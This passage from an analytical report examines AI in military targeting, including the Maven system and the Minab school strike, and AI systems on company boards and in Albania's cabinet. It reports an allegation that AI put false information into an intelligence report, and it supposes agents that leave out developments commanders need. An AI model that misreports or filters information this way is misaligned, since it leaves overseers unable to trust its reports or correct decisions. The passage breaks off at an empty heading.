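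A plan counts as viable and valid if it could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so a plan can pass and still be a bad idea. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced officers still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. Accounts differ on whether the software made things up. Collins reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said observers had seen no such errors. The title of The War Zone's article on the earlier experiment, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, suggests otherwise.

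Even with these reservations, the speed could change how armies organise their headquarters. War on the Rocks argues for smaller staffs that are harder for an enemy to find, with software collecting and combining much of the information. The cuts should spare the experienced officers who can challenge the software's output. The article acknowledges that officers may trust polished plans they did not build, and that a staff that has stopped planning by hand may be helpless when the network fails. An enemy could also mislead the software with decoys and false signals, and fewer people would be left to notice.

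If an army keeps only the experts and junior staff no longer draft plans, it will also need another way to train the experts' successors. The officers who caught the flaws in the machine plans presumably learned to do so by making plans themselves.

### Maven, from data to strike

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to pick out objects of interest in drone footage. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven now has more than 50,000 users.

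*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers use the Maven system to identify targets and plan strikes. Maven first combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It can list possible targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For a chosen target, it identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer can do all this by clicking on a screen. After the strike, Maven can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

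People supply much of the intelligence that Maven uses, and they review and approve its output. Under US doctrine, the chain from intelligence to strike has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, Maven helps gather information, analyse it and generate options. A commander formally makes the choice, but a lawyer or commander who reviews a target late in the chain may depend heavily on what the software has assembled.

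Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Klare says that from late 2024 Anthropic's Claude helped the system generate and rank target lists. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, in The Decoder, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), on the news site Semafor, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over the uses of its models, and other companies are taking its place.

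Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the same statement that they had cut the time to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different parts of the process. Neither shows how long a person spent on each target, which matters most for human judgement.

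US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one about every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long officers spent reviewing each target, because many people worked on the targets at once and some of the review took place before the war began. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). His statement describes who had formal authority, but how much effective authority the officers had depends on what they could check before they approved a target.

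### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

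Commanders may well keep control of the final choice. But a commander who relies on AI agents to watch the intelligence also relies on them to decide which developments are worth reporting. If the agents don't report signs that an enemy unit is withdrawing, the commander may choose freely among several ways to attack it without learning that an attack is unnecessary. Continuous scanning could also help, by catching a warning that busy analysts would have missed.

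Supervising the agents is a separate problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official who is enthusiastic about letting people across the department build their own agents. But the official, who does not work on Agent Network, considers tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expects that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Stanley says GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has over 60,000 agents.

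The department promises rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network, but its record on other projects gives some reason for doubt. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects out of more than 300. According to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects told the GAO that their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the review cannot show how Agent Network in particular will fare.

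### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times and based on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released the investigators' report, so its findings are known only second-hand.

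The death toll varies by source. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran's figure is at least 168, according to Chatham House, and Klare reports more than 170, most of them students. The Decoder's estimate of 120 counts only children.

The building stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019, a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected its entry.

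In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff put the site, still classified as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, now took several minutes.

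Investigators concluded that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. These personnel expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that its software failed at Minab. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract specifies.

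This part of the account looks most like a handover. Nobody had given Maven the authority to decide what to bomb, but some staff had left part of the checking to the software, which apparently was not doing it. The gap would not have appeared on an organisation chart, which would have shown human reviewers at every stage.

People who might have noticed the error had also gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

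### How much of the blame belongs to AI

In March, before this account appeared, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that a fixed site like the compound would probably have been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Human analysts had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images, or at least to add the school to the targeting database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

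Despite their differing headlines, the March and September accounts agree that people made the false classification and that it was in the records before anyone planned the strike. They differ on whether trust in the software helped the error go uncorrected. The September account deserves more weight on that question because its sources worked on the investigation, while several of Albergotti's sources described how targeting normally works. Still, anonymous officials may have reasons to spread the blame beyond their commanders, and Palantir has reasons to keep it away from its product.

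The school would quite possibly have been hit without Maven, since staff working by hand from the same database would have seen the same false entry. But software that speeds up targeting also means that any errors in the data are acted on sooner. Without it, staff would have needed far longer to prepare more than 1,000 targets, and with fewer targets they might have examined each one more closely.

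Critics draw wider conclusions from the strike than the investigators' account supports. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, told a newspaper that approval of targets could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on AI. The warning about the direction of US targeting is reasonable, but Minab is a single case. The officials told Bloomberg about a series of smaller failures, including reliance on AI, and did not say that Maven alone had caused the strike.

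It is unclear whether Centcom ordered target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. If Centcom ordered vetting and it still missed the school, the fault lies mainly with the data and the people who checked it. If Centcom did not order it, the haste and the misplaced trust in Maven matter more.

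AI could also help to prevent such errors. Some targeting experts want software to compare military targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to check targets in this way may now be partly right. The danger is that they will check even less themselves and that the feature will also miss errors.

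### Official findings and the September hearing

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

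The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that the internal report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cited sources as saying that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon officially said that the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the department to hand over the report.

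Three Democratic senators have separately asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter covers Minab and a second incident, in which US forces called off an interdiction after AI allegedly put false information into an intelligence report. The senators relied on press reports for both cases, and the material they released does not independently confirm either failure.

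The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Congress on these risks on 16 September (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other research and policy organisations and a university. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list. The hearing took place a few days before Bloomberg published the investigators' account, so the witnesses could not draw on it.

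### Target checks in Gaza

The commission added to its record an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the investigation in +972 Magazine in April 2024. In it, an intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, a figure that has since been widely repeated. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions. The Israeli army has said that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

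The figure comes from anonymous testimony, and one officer's habit may not have been the general practice. If it is accurate, the officer had time to confirm a detail or two but not to weigh the evidence that the person was a militant. The strike needed his approval, so he was in the loop, but he could hardly have exercised meaningful judgement.

More time might not have been enough at Minab. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the file and found only old images and an entry listing the school as a military facility. Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. They needed a current satellite image to compare with the old ones, or the note an analyst had written seven years earlier.

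## AI systems on company boards and in charge of businesses

Company directors usually have more time to decide than military officers who approve targets, but they also work from documents that other people prepared. Since 2014, several companies have used software in the boardroom, sometimes giving it a name and a seat.

| System | Organisation | What it works from | Does it vote? | Legal force of a vote |
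|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | Data on biotechnology companies | Accounts conflict | None |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Business data, financial reports, market trends, board discussions | No | None |
| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Regulations, board decisions since 2008, other fund documents | Yes, according to the fund | Doubtful |
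| MAIA (2025–26) | Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Investment proposals | Unclear | Unclear |
| Board assistant (2026) | Lloyds Banking Group, UK | Confidential board papers | No | None |

### VITAL's veto

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board. VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) assessed biotechnology companies as possible investments. In *The rise of AI board members*, an overview for the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) write that it evaluated more than 50 risk parameters, helped the firm avoid financial collapse and earned voting rights. Kole, however, describes it in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* as a non-voting member and says Hong Kong law prevented anything more. Board Agenda, a governance magazine, mentions a denial, at the time, that the technology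 was AI.

The directors adopted a rule that matters more than the dispute over VITAL's vote. Dmitriy Kaminskiy of Deep Knowledge Ventures said that the board had agreed not to make "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". With a vote, VITAL, as the sixth member of the board, could at most have turned a 3–2 majority into a tie, but under the rule it could stop any investment, even one that all five people wanted. Kole calls this a "veto-like power".

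The directors could have dropped the rule at any time, and VITAL couldn't force them to buy anything. But mistakes from this kind of veto are hard to notice. If the software wrongly rejected a good company, the firm never invested in it, so there was no loss to investigate.

### Aiden Insight, the observer

International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more modest position as a board observer (IHC, 2024). Observers can normally attend meetings and contribute but not vote, and Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer appointed by International Holding Board of Directors* confirms that Aiden's post is non-voting. Its listed duties include assessing risk, supporting strategic planning, and monitoring ethics and compliance.

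Aiden first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC reported that Aiden had analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends, and that its non-voting role "ensured that its contributions were purely data-driven". Lacking a vote doesn't ensure this, because the data an adviser receives, or the way its supplier built it, can still lead it to favour one option.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, developed Aiden with Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reports that G42 and IHC both belong to a business empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He also chairs IHC, so a company he controls supplied the system that monitors compliance for his board. There is no evidence that anyone slanted its advice, but few people would call a human observer with the same ties independent.

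Aiden has since been used outside the meetings. IHC (2025) described it as working closely with senior executives and "executing strategic tasks", and credited a different developer, aleria. A second version, which runs on IHC's own premises, produced strategic recommendations for the board after the first-quarter results for 2025. According to Zawya's *IHC unveils Aiden Insight 2.0*, it also includes AskIHC, a tool for quick queries about the business. Directors benefit when they can look things up without going through management. They should be more careful with the recommendations, because a system that helps executives with their work is poorly suited to giving the board a second opinion on it.

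### SKAI and the vote that may not count

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further than IHC. On 26 September 2025 the government, the fund's only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, to analyse regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has accumulated since its creation. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio, so that the information stays in the country.

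Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the Samruk-Kazyna fund pointed to a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, Ospanov (2025) replies that the special law settles who elects the directors but sets no criteria for who may be one, so the general law applies on that point. He does not call the AI's appointment unlawful, but his reading of the two laws is more convincing than the fund's.

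He also asks how the software can vote. Directors in Kazakhstan are not allowed to delegate their functions, but somebody has to upload SKAI's documents, configure its part in a meeting and sign any written ballot. A court might treat that as delegation. It's also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that the board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and 16 in which members voted in absentia. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. At least one of those six must have been an absentee meeting, where a human member would send in a written ballot, because the board met in person only five times all year. The fund's attendance table does not show who completed SKAI's ballot or how any member voted.

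An invalid decision could be expensive, because the board approves share issues, large borrowings and the sale of stakes in other companies. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the group to consider seeking written assurances that they will be compensated if a court strikes down a decision because of SKAI. The risk of a challenge is probably small, because only directors who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can bring one, along with the sole shareholder, the government, which appointed SKAI to the board.

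The fund has described SKAI inconsistently. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its later reporting on 2025, lists eight members and gives the title of independent director only to four humans, while SKAI is called a "member". A Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says that the board consists of "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* calls SKAI both a digital board member and a "new tool" for better-informed decisions.

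"Tool" may well be the more accurate word. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so under a simple majority its vote would have mattered only if they had split evenly, which seems unlikely on a board that the prime minister chairs and the government elects. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn what they were. Technology specialists told the same outlet that the appointment was a publicity stunt, though one thought the system could be useful if the fund prepared its data well.

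If SKAI proves influential, its prompts deserve more attention than its vote. "What are the main risks of this sale?" is likely to produce a different answer from "Does this sale meet the government's targets?", so whoever chooses the question has some control over what the other directors read. Giving the software a seat may make that person's influence harder to notice, because the advice appears to come from an independent colleague.

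### MAIA and the Lloyds assistant

In late 2024, Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund then managing $330 billion, announced plans to add an AI member to its investment committee (Kamel, 2024, *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025*). The system, called MAIA, now challenges top executives on their investment decisions, according to The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests* (2026), which draws on an interview with the fund's deputy chief executive. The fund's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, has more modestly called it an "AI copilot".

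It is unclear whether MAIA votes, and it may not matter much. According to The Circuit's *Mubadala’s Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund’s ‘AI copilot’ at conference in Pittsburgh*, the software interacts with both the committee and the outside teams that pitch investments. It therefore has a part in decisions while proposals are still taking shape. Teams that know the software will question them may write their proposals to suit it. The teams could become more rigorous, or they could learn which phrases get a project through.

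Lloyds Banking Group's trial, which became public in April 2026, is the least ambitious of the five. Retail Banker International reports that directors and senior executives use an AI tool to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and check for bias in decision-making. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, described it as a trial of tools that give faster analysis and "access to a broader range of perspectives".

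Most of the larger claims come from the supplier, Board Intelligence. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, said the software could reduce human bias in dealmaking and help assess executives' performance. She expects directors to later bring it into meetings on laptops, where it could interrupt to disagree or warn them of a trap. But she thinks giving it a formal legal vote would be a "dangerous leap". Quinn, in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, likewise suggests that the system could soon get a seat at the table, but without a vote.

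Preparation can still affect a decision a good deal. If the tool lists five questions about a proposed acquisition, directors will probably raise those and may not think of others. Board Intelligence's *AI raises the standard of board oversight* argues that AI is most useful when directors use it to question a paper before the discussion, not just to summarise it. That is a reasonable aim, and it would give the tool more influence over the meeting than SKAI is likely to get from its vote.

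### What company law allows

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Australia has a similar rule, and so does India, according to Chourasia's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* (2026). A board in these places can call software a member, but the title gives it none of a director's legal powers.

Board Agenda overstates the British rule by putting the UK in the same group. Bana and Julka explain that the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be an individual, but the others can be companies. Software still doesn't qualify because it is neither a person nor a company. Kole notes, however, that countries which accept directors other than natural persons leave open the possibility of an AI director, at least in principle.

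An investor could set up a small company, have it appointed as a director of a larger one, and arrange for it to follow a model's recommendations when voting. On paper, the director would be a company and its vote would be valid. In the UK, however, the small company would need a human director of its own, who would owe it a duty to exercise independent judgement. A company run entirely by software would need a legal system that requires no human anywhere in the chain. The British rule ensures that somebody can be held responsible, but that person might still only pass on the model's recommendation.

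Hanneke Faber, the chief executive of the technology manufacturer Logitech, has spoken in favour of adding an AI agent to her board. Kole wants regulators to define what AI board members may do, what duties they owe and whether they should sit on risk or technology committees, though she does not call for them to have full legal powers. She is concerned that systems like VITAL and Aiden have more influence than an ordinary tool but none of a director's obligations.

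Anyone who wants to give software a binding vote has to explain who would pay for its mistakes. Shareholders can sue a human director who neglects the job, which gives directors a reason to be careful, but software has no money to lose. Kole presumes that developers would be liable, which would disrupt the insurance that companies now buy for their boards. Each developer would also take on the risk of business decisions made by hundreds of customers, and many developers would presumably refuse or charge heavily for it.

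### Relying on the software's advice

Under current law, the human directors remain responsible. They owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and in the UK a duty to exercise independent judgement. Bana and Julka stress that directors cannot delegate these duties, and that blindly following a machine's recommendation is no defence against a negligence claim.

Directors may take advice, and some legal scholars would treat AI output like the opinion of an outside expert. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from another person whom they reasonably believe to be competent and whom the company selected with care. A model is not obviously a "person" in this sense. If a finance director uses a model to prepare a forecast, checks it and presents it to the board, the forecast is still an officer's report and the other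 directors can probably rely on it. A director who bases a vote on a chatbot's answer has a weaker claim to protection.

Bana and Julka would let a board use an AI system that isn't fully explainable, but they expect directors to oversee how the company selects, trains and validates the system, and to interpret and challenge its output. That is a lot to ask of part-time directors. Chourasia cites the accounting firm Grant Thornton's 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 executives, in which almost 75% of boards had approved major AI investments but 48% had not set expectations for governing AI.

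UK law can also impose some of a director's duties on a shadow director, someone without a seat on the board whose instructions the board is accustomed to following. The category was meant for people such as a dominant shareholder who runs a company from outside. It fits software badly because a program isn't a person and its supplier gives advice rather than instructions. A board could therefore follow a model as closely as it would a dominant shareholder, without anyone who built or supplied the model necessarily taking on a director's duties.

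Directors may still be responsible for a decision even if an AI system makes it. This gives them a strong reason to check the system's advice, provided that shareholders or courts can find out how they used it. If the minutes record only that the board "considered the analysis", shareholders and courts can't tell whether the directors tested it or simply accepted it.

### AI on the shareholders' side

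Shareholders are supposed to keep directors in check, and they too have begun to use AI to do it. They elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers and executive pay, usually by proxy, meaning that someone else casts the vote on their instructions. A large investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies and have to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Many funds have long bought research and voting recommendations from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis.

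Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues report in *Recent Developments for Directors* that large investors are piloting their own AI tools for proxy voting. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, use AI to search for a company's weak points, find shareholders who might support them and forecast votes. It is hard to tell from this how far any investor has let software decide, because a pilot could involve a tool that summarises proposals for an analyst or one that fills in the ballot.

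The rule that directors must be natural persons doesn't apply to shareholders, who can be companies or funds. The law also doesn't require a human to read each proposal before a vote is cast. Software could therefore gain real control over shareholder votes more easily than over board votes, and with less publicity.

Whether a fund loses judgement by using an AI tool to vote its shares depends on how it voted before. A fund that copied its adviser's recommendations had already handed over most of its votes, and a tool that applies the fund's own policy to each company might bring back some of the choice. The danger is that many funds would build their tools on the same few models, so that an error in how a model interprets pay reports, for example, would move all their votes in the same direction. Companies would also learn to write for the models. A board could then use one language model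 to draft its case for a merger while the main shareholders used others to assess it, and few people would read the whole document.

Some shareholders are trying to find out what boards do with AI. Thompson and colleagues report that shareholders have made more proposals on AI over the past two voting seasons, including calls for more disclosure on ethics, bias and effects on workers. The proposals have received modest support, but several led companies to promise stronger oversight or reporting. Kole expects companies to resist detailed disclosure because many see their use of AI as a competitive advantage.

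### Software in management

Most business decisions never reach the board. Managers set prices, choose suppliers and hire people, and software could take over many of these decisions without being appointed a director.

Companies have announced AI managers for almost as long as AI directors. In 2016 the Finnish company Tieto named a system called Alicia T. to the leadership of a new data business. Two years later Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said that the company's AI platform, Einstein, regularly attended executive meetings. More recently, Meta has worked on an AI clone of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which Chourasia describes as a way to extend an executive's presence and make staff feel more connected. Such a clone would be fairly harmless if it only answered questions about strategy, but if employees took its replies as approval to act, it would be making decisions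 in Zuckerberg's name that he might never hear about.

None of these announcements shows software running a business. Samruk-Kazyna's plans for its managers may matter more than SKAI's board seat. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board*, the fund wants 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years. It is developing AI assistants for seven areas, including procurement, finance, investments and risk management, and intends to combine them into a single SKAI assistant.

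A decision could count towards the 70% target as "involving" AI if the manager only asks for a summary before deciding, or if software recommends a supplier and the manager clicks to accept. A target of this kind gives managers a reason to consult the system even when it doesn't help, and it does not measure how often they disagree with it.

If managers use an AI system to help write a proposal and directors use the same system to help assess it, a mistake in the system's data may go unnoticed at both stages. Directors would then see a favourable review that appeared to be independent of the proposal.

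### How AI advice could strengthen a board

The best argument for giving directors such tools is that directors are meant to supervise executives, but nearly everything they know about the company comes from those executives. Bana and Julka suggest that AI could let directors study market data, competitors' disclosures and years of old board papers for themselves. A director could ask, for example, whether the forecasts for the last ten acquisitions came true, which would be tedious to check by hand and which few managers would want to raise.

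Aghion and Tirole's model gives an idea of what this might be worth. In the earlier example of a boss and a subordinate whose interests only partly coincide (α = 0.5), the boss knew the payoffs 10% of the time, signed the subordinate's proposal 81% of the time and had an expected payoff of about 0.5B. If a tool raised her chance of knowing the payoffs to 40%, she would sign his proposal only 54% of the time and her expected payoff would rise to 0.67B, not counting the effort of her own study. So AI can return effective authority to the person who formally holds it, but only if it supplies information that management did not select. A tool that only summarises the board papers would not do this.

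A junior director may hesitate to tell the chairman that his favourite project is failing, but an AI system has no career to protect and can report the problem at every meeting. This advantage is limited because the people who control the system do have careers, and they can restrict its access to data or change its prompts after an unwelcome answer. A human director who objects can demand an explanation, refuse to sign or resign in protest, and other people will notice.

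Bana and Julka describe how researchers brought AI into the executive meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian company. The AI led executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed, but it helped mainly by interrupting settled ways of thinking and slowing the discussion enough for people to reflect. The researchers concluded that the benefit depended heavily on active, critical participants. This finding makes sense, although it comes from a single company and better discussion may not lead to better decisions. It also suggests that a system like SKAI will be least useful when members vote in absentia, since there is no discussion to interrupt.

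### Secrets, shared errors and unread papers

Boards discuss takeovers, lawsuits and the possible dismissal of executives, so the most immediate objection to using AI in their meetings is confidentiality. Burges Salmon's *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK boardrooms* reports a survey in which 37% of respondents favoured AI in the boardroom, 36% opposed it and 27% were undecided. People on both sides worried that an AI record of a meeting could be demanded as evidence in court, or that the company could lose the legal protection that keeps its lawyers' advice private. Directors may also stop speaking frankly if they expect a verbatim record.

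Running the software on the company's own machines, as IHC does, keeps information from leaking to an outside supplier, but not from one director to another. When directors investigate a colleague, they ask him to leave the room. An assistant that serves the whole board may still retain the discussion and draw on it when he later asks an innocent question. To prevent this, the company would have to separate the records in advance, even for investigations it did not foresee.

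Shared errors are a less obvious danger. If five directors read a proposal and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, all five will miss it about 0.24% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. If they instead rely on a summary that omits such flaws 10% of the time, and nobody reads the original, the board will miss the flaw about forty times as often, even though the summary is three times as reliable as any one director. Real directors share blind spots, so the true gap would be smaller, but a board has several members partly so that one can catch what another overlooked.

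The example depends on directors who stop reading the board papers, and the temptation to do so is plain. Bana and Julka cite a study by SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells business software, so it has an interest in that result, and executives who express confidence in AI in a survey may not rely on it when voting on a billion-dollar merger. Still, a director with 400 pages to read by Monday and a two-page summary she trusts will find it easy to put the papers aside, and the minutes will list her as present whether or not she read them.

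## AI systems in ministries and public administration

A benefits claimant can't switch to another welfare agency in the way that a shareholder who distrusts a company's board can sell their shares. The law therefore usually names the official who may make each public decision and lets the people affected appeal. In September 2025, Albania's government announced that an AI system would join the cabinet, which raised the question of how software fits into this arrangement.

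### Diella's appointment

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services and obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's public services website. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister who would oversee all public procurement, the state's purchases of goods, services and building work. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

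Rama was responding to corruption in public procurement. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named this corruption as an obstacle. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites data showing that prosecutors had brought corruption-related cases against 30 former high officials and that courts had convicted 10 officials.

Albania's new AI minister, Diella, has no building, staff or budget of its own, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), a news agency report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's digital systems, developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. When the avatar first addressed parliament, in a recorded video, Prime Minister Edi Rama had to give it part of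 his own speaking time. He explained that the presidential decree listed Diella among his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

### Who is legally responsible

Two presidential decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025, made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud. The decrees only partly answer this, because they don't specify who is responsible for a particular contract. According to the report in the Uruguayan paper, nobody was ever named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

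Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a ministerial post that the constitution does not provide for, and that Diella did not meet the criteria for a minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It did not rule on the merits, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). It found that it could not review the decrees because they addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, and that the members lacked standing to raise a dispute over powers.

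According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court called Diella a platform without legal personality and found nothing in the decrees to show that anyone had appointed it to the cabinet. The opposition had objected that software can't be a minister because it isn't a person. The majority replied, in effect, that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella for the same reason.

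Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government could not dismiss the title as a matter of image. The majority is more convincing on legal power, since the decrees gave Diella none. But the dissenters have a point about the title, because a procurement officer may find it harder to reject a recommendation from "the minister" than the same one from a database.

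The court added that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the body or official legally assigned a decision always remains responsible for it. An officer who signs a contract award prepared by software would therefore be responsible for it, even if she lacked the time or information to check it. The court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. Albania had little of this in place in late 2025, when two Albanian civil-society groups found that the existing rules offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025).

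### Announced and exercised powers

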